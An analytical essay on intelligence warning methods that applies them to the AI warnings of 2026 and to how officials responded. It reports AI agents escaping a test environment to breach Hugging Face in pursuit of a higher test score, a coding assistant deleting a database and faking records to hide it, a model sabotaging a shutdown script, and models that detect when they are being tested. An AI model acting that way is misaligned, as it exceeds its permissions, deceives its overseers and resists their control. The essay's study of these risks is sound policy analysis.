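| Stable | Can analysts compare it over time? | Japan changed its radio call signs a week before Pearl Harbor. |
| Unique | Does it point to this threat and no other explanation? | Egyptian troops near the Suez Canal could have been there for an exercise. |

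Few indicators have all six qualities, and the first and last often conflict because early signs usually have several possible explanations. The departure of Soviet families from Egypt and Syria in 1973 had almost no likely explanation except a coming war, but Israel learned of it less than two days before the attack. An enemy can also fake an indicator if he guesses that someone is watching it, as Egypt did when it announced that it had released reservists.

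Indicators work best when an attacker has to take certain steps before attacking. They are less useful for revolutions or financial panics, because the conditions for a crisis can exist for years before a small event sets it off. Proctor also mentions a study at his university, which suggested that analysts sometimes drew up indicators for a threat and then did not follow up on them enough. He suspects they were under pressure to move on to the next topic.

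### Watch conditions and the room to decide

The Defense Warning Network uses a scale of four "watch conditions" to tell officials how close a threat is. Condition 4 means that the environment could produce a crisis, condition 3 that a crisis is possible, condition 2 that it is probable and condition 1 that it is imminent. In the network's model, which Proctor reproduces, officials lose "decision space" at each step: they have less time and fewer ways to prevent the threat. They have the most freedom at condition 4, when they don't yet know exactly what problem they face, and can do little by condition 1, when the problem is clear. The model also shows two risks, unintended escalation, which presumably comes from acting too early, and advantage to the adversary, which presumably comes from acting too late.

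Officials are less likely to overlook a change of condition than a slightly gloomier paragraph in a daily report. They can also agree beforehand which measures each change will trigger, with cheap ones at condition 4 and expensive ones later. In 2001 such a scale might have helped the president see how the item of 6 August differed from the 35 earlier ones that year on Bin Ladin or al-Qaeda.

Proctor considers this arguably the best theoretical model of warning but objects that it shows every threat approaching in a straight line. Some threats stay distant for years and then escalate within days after a shock. Others come close and stay there, as when a country's economy has been a month from collapse for three years. Forces on high alert against such a threat eventually have to stand down, and the attack may come as soon as they do. Proctor recommends drawing each threat's path over time,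 although he admits that this will not solve the problem.

The scale also makes it harder to decide how often to warn. If analysts report only when the condition changes, officials may hear nothing for months and conclude that nobody is watching, but they may stop listening if analysts report every small shift.

### Copple's objection to waiting for clear warning

Copple thinks many people in Washington below the most senior officers expect unambiguous warning of a war in time to make final preparations. She wants military planners to drop that expectation and write plans that start on ambiguous warning, based on the enemy's posture and readiness to fight. Her main examples are Pearl Harbor and Israel's defence plan of 1973, which assumed 48 hours' clear notice.

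Copple chose two disasters, and she gives no count to support her claim that there have been dozens of such cases for every success like Ukraine. Ambiguous warnings are also very common. Egypt's exercises gave Israel such warnings every year, and a plan to call up the reserves each time would have been ruinously expensive.

Her argument is strongest for measures that take longer to carry out than a clear warning is likely to allow. If calling up an army takes two days and the enemy can probably hide his intentions until the last few hours, a plan that waits for certainty will fail even if the intelligence service does its job well. Planners can compare the time a measure needs with the warning they are likely to get before a crisis begins. Where the measure needs longer, they can start part of it early, find a faster substitute or keep more forces ready all the time.

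### Should analysts persuade or inform?

Western intelligence services try not to recommend policy, but a warning that changes nobody's mind achieves little. Davis wants analysts to be convincing and to help with the response by identifying possible measures and weighing their costs and benefits, while officials recommend and choose. To do this well, analysts would need to learn more about their own government. Davis recalls a CIA deputy director who said that his analysts understood how every government in the world worked except their own. In his work on COVID-19, Dahl similarly argues that analysts must be ready to push harder if officials are not hearing them.

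The strongest evidence for caution is the American warning about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. In KCSI's essay, Grønning and Stenslie use it to show that a false alarm can do as much harm as a missed threat. President George W. Bush acted on the warning and invaded Iraq, and the war killed hundreds of thousands of people. A warning can therefore fail even when officials act on it. An analyst's ability to persuade officials is useful only if the analysis is sound, and the analysts who push hardest are not always right.

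Davis concedes that working closely with officials can also distort analysis, and cites American experience in Vietnam and Central America. But he cites a 1996 commission on the intelligence agencies, which found that keeping analysts at a distance from officials did more harm, because officials ignored analysis from people they had little contact with. He proposes involving officials from the start in choosing both the topics and the indicators, so that they recognise their own reasoning when an indicator appears. His rough model is Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, where officials and intelligence officers write assessments together, though he admits he may be romanticising it.

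Proctor suggests a compromise in which analysts try to persuade officials about the nature of the threat and prompt a decision, but do not argue for a particular decision. In the terms that Meyer and colleagues use, analysts would argue for the knowledge and relevance claims and leave the action claim to others. That seems the most sensible division, although anyone who lists options can still favour some by leaving others out. Including "do nothing" and its likely consequences on every list would help.

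Proctor also wants analysts to address a warning to a named person and find out whether it led to a decision. He has little respect for warning language in the last paragraph of a routine report, which he thinks an agency usually adds to protect itself from later blame.

### Does warning need its own staff?

Gentry and Gordon strongly oppose the idea that every analyst is a warning analyst. They say US agencies have worked on that basis since abolishing two specialist posts, the National Intelligence Officer for Warning and an independent warning deputy on the Joint Staff. They think few people are good at warning. Grabo agreed, and listed qualities that good warning analysts have, such as initiative, a willingness to risk being wrong and indifference to rewards.

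Proctor replies that any good analyst needs these qualities. He thinks analysts' aims matter more, and cites a 1992 government task force, which found that warning analysts notice dangers mainly because they set out to look for them.

Davis would leave most strategic warning to ordinary units, whose analysts have better data, deeper knowledge of the subject and contacts among officials. Specialists can also turn warning into a routine. One senior official complained to US intelligence about lists of warnings that seemed written only to meet weekly deadlines and quotas.

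But ordinary units have trouble finding time for warning. Officials mostly want to know about this week's events, and agencies promote analysts partly for how much they publish. Analysts also find it hard to challenge a judgement they have published many times. Even Davis says that every analyst is a warning officer only "if intent rather than effect is the standard". Warning can be neglected under either system, because people may leave it to the specialists or, where it is everyone's job, assume that a colleague is doing it.

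The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Davis wanted to keep the National Intelligence Officer for Warning, who would write independent warnings and give analysts a temporary refuge from their own units. Gentry and Gordon appear to prefer a mixture of specialists and ordinary analysts to a fully separate service. Proctor thinks most analysts could learn to warn, but that agencies should not count on it. He suggests putting someone in charge of warning who can sometimes assign tasks to other analysts.

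What happened in the summer of 2001 is a reason to give somebody this responsibility. The CIA's Counterterrorist Center had many experts who warned constantly, but none of them had drawn up indicators for an attack using aircraft.

### The August 2001 brief, rewritten as an illustration

The following version of the item that President Bush received on 6 August 2001 is an illustration. Its wording is invented, but it uses only information that the CIA had by that date.

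> **Judgement.** Al-Qaeda intends to attack inside the United States and may already have people in the country to help. The threat is current, but the CIA does not know the date, target or method. Bin Ladin may have delayed his plans, but there is no sign that he has dropped them. Much of the evidence of his intentions is about three years old, but the CIA still relies on it because his associates were watching the US embassies in East Africa five years before al-Qaeda bombed them. In June a new report said that Khalid Sheikh Mohammed was recruiting people to join colleagues already in the United States. A 1998 report of a planned hijacking remains unconfirmed. The CIA assumes, but has not checked, that the FBI is investigating the people most likely to take part. **Signposts.** Any agency that sees one of these should tell the Counterterrorism Security Group the same day: (1) a known associate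 of al-Qaeda enters the United States or is found to be living there; (2) someone with extremist connections seeks explosives, or seeks training or work involving aircraft; or (3) a new and independent source describes a plan for an attack inside the country.

A page of options would go with it.

| Option | Responsible agency | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Order all 56 field offices to question informants and look for plots | FBI | Low, mainly agents' time taken from other cases |
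| Check the names of known al-Qaeda associates against visa and entry records, and give the FBI the results | CIA, with the immigration service | Low in money, but with some risk of exposing sources |
| Tighten checks on air passengers for 60 days | FAA | High, because of delays, expense to airlines and public alarm |

The CIA could not have recommended any of these, so Clarke's group would have been the natural choice to write the second page. The options do not depend much on hindsight, because according to Davis, studies before the attacks had already begun to recommend tougher passenger checks, closer cooperation between intelligence and law enforcement, and stricter immigration enforcement. Under the cost-loss rule, the first two options were cheap enough to start at once, while the third could reasonably have waited for a signpost.

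The rewritten item would have replaced the falsely reassuring figure of 70 FBI investigations with a statement that nobody had checked whether the FBI was investigating the right people. The options would also have made it harder for Rice and Ashcroft to take the FBI's efforts for granted. If Bush had chosen the first option, someone could have asked the FBI for a copy of the order.

The signposts might have helped most in late August. Under the first, news of Mihdhar's return would have gone to Clarke's group the same day instead of into a routine request. The second would probably have covered Moussaoui, so the same officials would have heard about both cases within days of each other. An order to the field offices might also have uncovered the Phoenix memo.

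Bush would still have had no date or target. Tighter passenger checks would have been aimed at bombs and hostage-taking, not suicide hijacking. The FBI would still have needed luck to find Mihdhar and Hazmi in time. Officials tired of hearing about Bin Ladin could have read both pages and chosen to do nothing, although by the standard in KCSI's essay that deliberate choice would at least have been a response.

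The second signpost is the hardest to defend against the charge that it relies on hindsight. An analyst in August 2001 might well have written about rented trucks and fertiliser instead of aircraft, since extremists had used a truck bomb at the World Trade Center in 1993. A broad search for extremists with an interest in flying would also have turned up some harmless students. The first is easier to defend, because the original item already said that al-Qaeda members had lived in the United States or travelled there for years.

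## General and specific warnings about AI, and what officials did

In 2026, officials in Washington and London received a series of warnings about artificial intelligence within about eight months. The warnings varied widely in how detailed they were, so the speed and strength of the officials' responses can be compared. The same comparison can't be made for President Bush, because nobody can know how he would have responded to a better brief.

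The vaguest warnings about AI were category-level: they described a kind of danger but no particular system, actor, date or target. Others described what a specific, named AI model built by a company could do. The most detailed were reports of incidents that had already happened. None was tactical warning in the full sense, because nobody told officials that a certain group would use a certain model against a certain target. By Davis's definition, a notice that a new model can break into computer networks is still strategic warning, because it concerns the means available to an attacker rather than a particular attack.

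Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, doubted that officials could keep up with AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he likened political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree. Some officials acted much faster than that comparison suggests, at least when the response was easy.

### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

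On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it declined to release to the public. The company's tests had shown that the model could find hidden weaknesses in software faster, and on a larger scale, than any existing tool or human effort. According to *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, in the Yale Journal on Regulation, Anthropic worked with the federal government to let a small group of vetted companies use the model for defence.

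The same day, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell summoned the heads of large banks to the Treasury. They wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risk and were protecting their systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, later confirmed the meeting on television (Claims Journal, *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say*, 2026).

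The response within hours was less impressive than it looks. Some officials almost certainly knew about the model before the public did, because Anthropic had worked with the government on the restricted release. Many of the bankers were already in Washington for another meeting, and Bessent and Powell asked them to do little more than listen and check their own defences.

In Britain, the warning came from the government's AI Security Institute. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* was public by 14 April, when Willison (2026) linked to it on his blog. The institute gave Mythos exercises in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Mythos succeeded in 73% of the expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The testers also had it attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that they estimated would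 take a person about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete the whole task, which it did in three of its ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model.

The institute acknowledged that nobody was defending the simulated network and that the model was not penalised for actions that would normally set off an alarm. The results therefore showed that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it access to the network, but not whether it could attack well-defended ones. The institute also recommended mostly basic measures to organisations, such as installing updates, controlling access and keeping proper logs. The CIA analyst who drafted the item of 6 August 2001 was not allowed to make recommendations, but she could have separated evidence from inference as clearly as the institute did.

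On 15 April, eight days after Anthropic's announcement, the technology secretary and the security minister wrote an open letter to business leaders, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). They cited the institute's tests and its estimate that the abilities of the most advanced models were doubling every four months, when the doubling time had been eight. They asked companies to discuss cyber risk at board level, get certified under the government's Cyber Essentials scheme, and sign up for free alerts from the National Cyber Security Centre. The ministers acknowledged that they would recommend the same precautions against ordinary criminals, which is a reason to take those precautions under the cost-loss rule.

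Ofcom, the communications regulator, sent a similar letter to operators of essential services a week later, but described the threat a little differently. Kendall and Jarvis had called Mythos "substantially more capable" at attack than any model the institute had assessed before. Ofcom called it "incrementally more capable" and, in the next sentence, "a clear escalation", which might well have left operators who read only that letter unsure how much the threat had grown. By May the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority were assessing the risk and planning to brief banks, insurers and exchanges, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

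Washington took much longer to act on anything that would affect AI developers themselves. On 2 June, eight weeks after the announcement, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI, which NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) connects with the alarm over Mythos. He had been due to sign a broader version on 21 May but put it off because he disliked "certain aspects" of it. The postponement reportedly followed calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and from technology executives (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026).

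The draft had asked companies to let the government examine their most capable models 90 days before release. The final order asked for up to 30 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Some people had wanted a mandatory scheme, but Sacks secured a voluntary one, according to a source cited in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). The published order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), opens with a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". PPC Land (2026) noted that the scheme closely resembles a mandatory one from the Biden years, which Trump had revoked in January 2025.

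The order was still of some use. CIO Dive describes its aim as giving the government and the operators of critical infrastructure time to prepare for what new models can do. But officials took eight weeks to produce a voluntary scheme in response to the same warning that had led them to bring bankers to the Treasury in a day, and the warning was no less specific in June than in April. The meeting needed only two officials to arrange it, while the order had opponents who could telephone the president.

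### The breach at Hugging Face, July 2026

On 21 July OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that AI agents it was testing (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) had escaped from a closed environment and broken into at least two outside companies. The companies were Modal Labs and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The agents had been trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the incident the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training.

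OpenAI reported an event that had already happened, with a named developer and named victims, so officials no longer had to take the possibility on trust. Two days later Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would require developers to keep the ability to stop their largest systems and to report serious incidents within 15 days. The Department of Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or a shutdown, and fine a company up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

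Lieu and Moran may well have started writing the bill before the disclosure, since two days is very little time to write one so detailed. The bill also might not have covered the breach that made it newsworthy. It applies to systems that companies offer to customers, and to incidents outside "structured testing", but the breach began inside one of OpenAI's own tests and involved a model the company had not released.

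On 26 November, 18 weeks after its introduction, the bill was still in committee. Lieu hoped to pass it before the new Congress met in January. He also cosponsored a bill to protect AI whistleblowers, which had been in committee since May 2025 without a session to amend it. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills by mid-September. Members of Congress can introduce a bill with very little effort, so counting introduced bills as official action would make Congress look very responsive to nearly every issue.

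Inquiries are a better measure because they require staff and can compel answers. In September, Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* that Senator Josh Hawley had opened one. That was about seven weeks after OpenAI's disclosure.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, began investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers before OpenAI disclosed the breach, according to a second Axios report, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety*. The disclosure therefore cannot have prompted the inquiry. But an FTC official confirmed the inquiry to Reuters on 30 September, and someone who knew only the public dates would have thought that the breach led to the strongest federal action of the year.

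Officials also can't respond to an incident until someone tells them about it. Another case from 2026 involved access in June to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of the incident in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, more than two months after it happened.

### OpenAI's statements on Astra, August and September 2026

On 7 August OpenAI warned that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had done so well in early tests that the company could not rule out a "Critical" cyber risk, the highest level in its internal rules. A model at that level can find unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems, or attack such systems, with little or no human guidance. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the assessment as preliminary. OpenAI said it was publishing the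 assessment to be open with the public and with safety specialists about a "potential shift in capabilities", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags Possibly 'Critical' Cybersecurity Capabilities Of Its Upcoming AI Model Astra* (2026).

OpenAI planned to ask government agencies to help test Astra before release, and otherwise left little for officials to do. It paused any work on the model that did not meet its stricter security requirements and limited the model's access to the internet. At the start of September, it concluded that Astra had indeed reached the Critical level (Kovacs, *OpenAI’s Astra Crosses ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days*, 2026). It then launched the model, and on 3 September it promised $1 billion in tools, training and technical help for organisations that run essential services, starting in the United States (The Straits Times, *OpenAI commits US$1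 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny*, 2026). Britain's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Astra, and The Next Web reported its findings on 28 September.

This warning came four months after the one about Mythos. It was similarly specific and seemed at least as strong, because the developer itself had put the model in its top category of risk. Yet there seems to have been no summons of bankers and no letter from ministers. Officials may have thought that their April advice already covered it, or that a company that had restricted its own model needed less pushing. A second warning of the same kind is also less startling than the first.

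### Warnings about AI in general

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the breach, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI's abilities might then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of that work.

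Some of the press read this as a demand for an immediate slowdown. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) said the staff had urged the government to slow development. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) was closer to the text, saying the signatories wanted help building tools that could slow AI down if that ever became necessary.

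The statement was general partly because that made it easier to sign. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* found considerable disagreement in signatories' comments. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, would have been more explicit about the risk of human extinction, but praised the wording because it let people sign without sharing any particular view of the danger. A statement that named a deadline or a rule would surely have lost some signatories. Agencies that have to agree on a joint estimate may face the same problem, though an analyst writing alone doesn't.

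Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed, and their companies endorsed the idea of pacing. The government had to act, and no single official could have delivered what the signatories wanted. Seven weeks later, on 15 September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that lawmakers had reached no consensus and that Trump still opposed regulation. The closest thing to an international effort came on 25 September, when the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the most advanced AI, according to Axios. The announcement followed a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, and the employees may not have influenced it.

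Amodei repeated the warning under his own name on 12 September, in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, according to the news agency ANI. By 14 September Trump had rejected the idea of guardrails, saying that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, Axios reported. His reaction came as quickly as the Kill Switch Act. If he considered the proposal before rejecting it, the rejection counts as a response by Grønning and Stenslie's standard.

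On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. It has no legal force, and the Associated Press described it as a promise by the companies to police themselves. The signing came 17 days after Amodei's essay, nine weeks after the employees' statement and ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed the breach. The public record does not show which of these prompted the accord. If it was the essay, a general warning led to a presidential agreement in less than a third of the time that the Mythos order took. If it was the breach, the response to a very specific report took ten weeks and was only voluntary.

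Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped to found modern AI, spoke to members of Congress in private on 16 September. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) lists Ajeya Cotra, who investigated the Hugging Face breach, among the other speakers. Hinton thought that lawmakers had "maybe a year, but not much more than a year" to put safeguards in place, and said that AI was already designing better AI. "We need to slow down," he told reporters. His audience could legislate, but the House was about to leave for the election campaign, according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026).

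A week later, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and a new federal department for AI, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The proposal does not count as a response to Hinton, because Sanders had arranged the briefing and hardly needed persuading. After the briefing, Sanders spoke of a growing sense of urgency among members of Congress, according to Cumhuriyet's *Nobel ödüllü bilim insanı Geoffrey Hinton yapay zeka konusunda uyarıda bulundu*. On 2 December, eleven weeks later, he called AI a national emergency on the Senate floor and was still demanding the ban.

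Amodei's own requests had become more precise by then. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and would wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve its successors. He also called for a legal speed limit on AI that builds itself. *Call Me A Radical* (Phillips, 2026) reports that this drew immediate criticism from the industry. A specific proposal is easier both to carry out and to oppose than a general wish for better tools.

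### Did detail make officials act?

The table lists the six main warnings by date. It leaves out the FTC inquiry, which OpenAI's disclosure did not cause, and the Medicare case, where the main delay came before officials knew.

| Warning (2026) | What it named | Main request | First official response | Strongest official response by early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos, 7 April | One model and what it could do | Take basic precautions | Meeting with bankers, same day | Voluntary review of new models, after 8 weeks |
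| Hugging Face breach, 21 July | A developer and its victims | None | House bill, after 2 days | Senate inquiry, after about 7 weeks |
| Employees' statement, 28 July | Automated AI research | Support international work on pacing | Dialogue with China, after 8 weeks (link uncertain) | Voluntary accord, after 9 weeks (link uncertain) |
| Astra, 7 August | One model and a level of risk | Help test it | Published test results, after 7 weeks | The same |
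| Amodei's essay, 12 September | The pace of AI development | Coordinate and cooperate | Trump's refusal, after 2 days | Voluntary accord, after 17 days (link uncertain) |
| Hinton's briefing, 16 September | Loss of control, perhaps within years | Slow AI down | Proposed ban, after 1 week, from the briefing's organiser | None clearly due to it |

The specific warnings drew somewhat faster responses than the general ones, but not much stronger ones. Mythos and the breach each drew some official action within two days, while the only responses to general warnings that came as quickly were rejections. By early December, none of the six warnings had led to a binding federal rule for AI developers. That is a short time for legislation, since Norway's Security Act took years.

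Even the faster response to specific warnings may have little to do with their detail. Officials who responded to Mythos could take small steps on their own authority, such as signing a letter to businesses. An international system for pacing AI research needs the cooperation of other governments, methods that nobody has yet invented and the consent of competing companies. The specific warnings mostly came with much smaller requests than the general ones. To separate the effect of detail from the effect of the request's size, one would need to see whether officials ignored a general warning that came with a small request, such as asking every ministry to name someone responsible for AI incidents.

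The Mythos case is the nearest thing to such a test, because officials responded to the same warning in different ways. They briefed bankers at once, wrote to businesses within days, and weakened the one measure that would have inconvenienced AI companies. How burdensome each measure was, and for whom, predicts these responses better than the specificity of the warning does. The cost-loss rule would predict roughly this pattern, except that the most important cost in May was apparently political.

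The warnings also came from different kinds of sources. Kendall and Jarvis relied on an institute inside their own government, and Bessent and Powell on a company that was giving up sales to make its point. Officials saw Hinton and the employees as outsiders, although the employees knew the technology as well as anyone. Meyer's work on warnings of war suggests that trust in the source matters a good deal, so some of the difference in how officials responded may come from who gave the warning rather than how detailed it was.

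The six warnings were also not independent. The employees published a week after OpenAI disclosed the breach, and Hinton called the breach a "little Chernobyl", according to Mint's *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton warns humans running out of time*. People probably took both general warnings more seriously because of this specific incident. thezvi thought that people could reasonably disagree, both before and after the breach, about how soon to intervene, but wrote that news of the breach should affect their view.

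General warnings also helped produce specific ones. The AI Security Institute had been tracking the cyber abilities of AI models since 2023, when the best of them could barely manage beginners' tasks. Because it already had testers, exercises and several years of results for comparison, it could say within days how far Mythos had moved beyond earlier models. Governments set up such bodies in response to general warnings, since they had little else to go on at the time. Davis argued that good strategic warning secures funding for the people who later detect particular threats. This looks like an example, although the institute detected a new ability rather than a plot.

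It will be even harder to say what causes Congress's next move. Democrats won both houses in November, and 56% of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Many of them presumably had electricity bills and local building projects in mind, not rogue agents. A House group on AI safety formed the same month and plans to act as a rapid-response body when AI systems malfunction, which seems to be a lesson from Hugging Face. The group has more than two dozen members, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

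Both kinds of warning seem to have influenced one bill, the FRONTIER Act, on the oversight of the most advanced models. It grew out of a draft that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had released in June, before the breach. In November Trahan was rewriting it. According to Lau and colleagues, her version would expand the reporting of safety incidents and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build their successors, the danger the employees had described in July. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reports that he still hoped to pass the summer version before the new Congress met on 3 January.

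## How far the lessons of intelligence warning apply to AI

By 2026 a few writers were applying the methods of intelligence warning directly to AI. The most detailed attempt is *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a paper for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. It is about loss of control, in which an AI system goes so far beyond its authorised limits that its operators can't prevent, contain or undo the result.

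### Indicators for AI

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues distinguish indicators, the behaviours to watch for, from indications, the documented evidence that they are occurring. They propose seven indicators: scheming (secretly pursuing a goal while appearing to obey), deception, manipulation of users, resistance to shutdown, acquiring resources without permission, competent pursuit of the wrong goal, and gradual drift from safe behaviour. They report indications of all seven. In 2025, for example, an AI coding assistant deleted a live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing, then created more than 4,000 fake user records that hid the deletion. In the first experiments by Palisade Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 trials.

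Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also propose a warning scale. At level 1, the behaviours appear only in research. At level 2 there are isolated incidents in products people use, and at level 3 consistent patterns across several products. Level 4 covers widespread incidents, concealment and measurable harm, and at level 5 nobody can regain control. They decline to say which level applied when they wrote.

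Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' definitions would make it hard to assign a level to the deletion of the database. It was one incident, quickly contained, which suggests level 2. But they find three of their indicators in it, and three indicators in a single case is one of the signs of level 4. Officials could not easily tie a response to a scale that places the same event at two levels. The paper leaves the responses to later publications.

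Other writers worry more that nobody is responsible for putting the evidence together. *From Benchmark to Threat Model*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls AI a "warning failure" in its early stages, because safety researchers, economists and testers each hold part of the evidence and nobody combines it. *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026), an article by the official who led the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency from 2021 to 2025, compares the AI incidents of summer 2026 with the reports of summer 2001. It proposes a council of AI developers and intelligence officials that would write down each week the most dangerous plausible explanation of recent incidents, the evidence for and against it, and what to do if it were true. The assessment would go to one senior White House official with the authority to order tests or start an emergency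 response.

Both pieces assume that the signs before Pearl Harbor or September 11 were already available and only needed to be put together, which Dahl disputes. Even if he is right, the proposal for a single accountable official is sound, because in 2001 nobody was responsible for turning the reports into a decision. The weekly timetable is riskier, because people might soon stop reading the council's reports if it produced a worst case every week.

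### What carries over

The main lesson of the cost-loss rule seems to carry over to AI, though none of these writers applies it there. A category-level warning seldom justifies a costly halt, because officials don't know which system to stop, for how long, or how much of the danger a halt would remove. The same warning can justify inexpensive, lasting measures and an agreement on what would trigger more expensive ones.

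One objection is that the loss might be irreversible. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues argue that even a 5% chance of the worst case should make loss of control a national priority. If the possible loss is large enough, even a small chance of it can justify almost any sacrifice, but only for a measure that works. A halt by one company or country may reduce the risk only a little if its rivals continue. An international halt would reduce it more, if governments could agree on one and verify compliance. The objection is therefore a better argument for paying to develop such an agreement than for stopping alone.

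Several groups have tried to identify measures worth taking whatever happens. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) reports on a meeting of about 80 people at the US Capitol in September 2025. They disagreed widely about how soon very advanced AI would arrive, but broadly agreed on "no-regrets" steps such as contingency planning and improving technical expertise in government. The federation also suggests creating a coordinating office modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center, which combines US intelligence on terrorism.

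*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to choose such measures. Planners usually rank threats by likelihood and prepare for the worst of them. Mengesha and colleagues instead collect varied scenarios, ask what a government would have to be able to do in each, and look for abilities that many scenarios require. In a small trial, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the decision rules they tried. If that result held up, a government could start preparing before anyone agreed on how likely each danger was.

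Mengesha and colleagues rated only 13 of 65 abilities in the trial, and did so themselves, so they treat the rankings as illustrations. Two of their results also limit the case for cheap measures. When they counted only abilities that could end a crisis, mobilising institutions fell sharply in the rankings and containing models already in use rose. Some loss-of-control scenarios also needed 12 of the 13 abilities, with no substitute for any. A government that bought only the six cheapest would be little safer in those scenarios, though it might be much safer in others.

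*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the general difficulty as an "evidence dilemma". AI abilities improve quickly, while evidence about the risks appears slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, which governments commissioned after a summit in 2023. It describes what experts know and makes no policy recommendations.

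Britain's influenza plan shows that the first danger is real, because it did not prepare officials for the virus that came. But officials can act early without choosing a permanent rule. In 2025 several AI companies could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological weapons. According to Bengio and colleagues, the companies released the models with extra safeguards, which they could presumably relax if later evidence was reassuring. Agreeing on a trigger similarly lets officials choose a response early but wait for later evidence before starting it.

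### Where the comparison weakens

Israeli analysts in 1973 had to work out what Egypt intended. When the danger is an AI system acting by itself, there is often no enemy government with plans to discover. *From Benchmark to Threat Model* argues that an AI system's intentions are too ambiguous to assess, so analysts should judge what it can do. This removes one of the hardest parts of warning, but only for accidents. If criminals or a hostile state use the system, analysts still have to find out what those users want.

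Developers can test an AI system before they release it, whereas no intelligence service could test the Egyptian army. A good test can trigger a response without anyone having to forecast when a model will become dangerous. But Bengio and colleagues say that reliable testing has become harder because models more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. The effect resembles deception by an enemy, even if nobody planned it. Testing before release also does not always prevent harm, because the harm can occur during the test, as it did when agents broke into Hugging Face.

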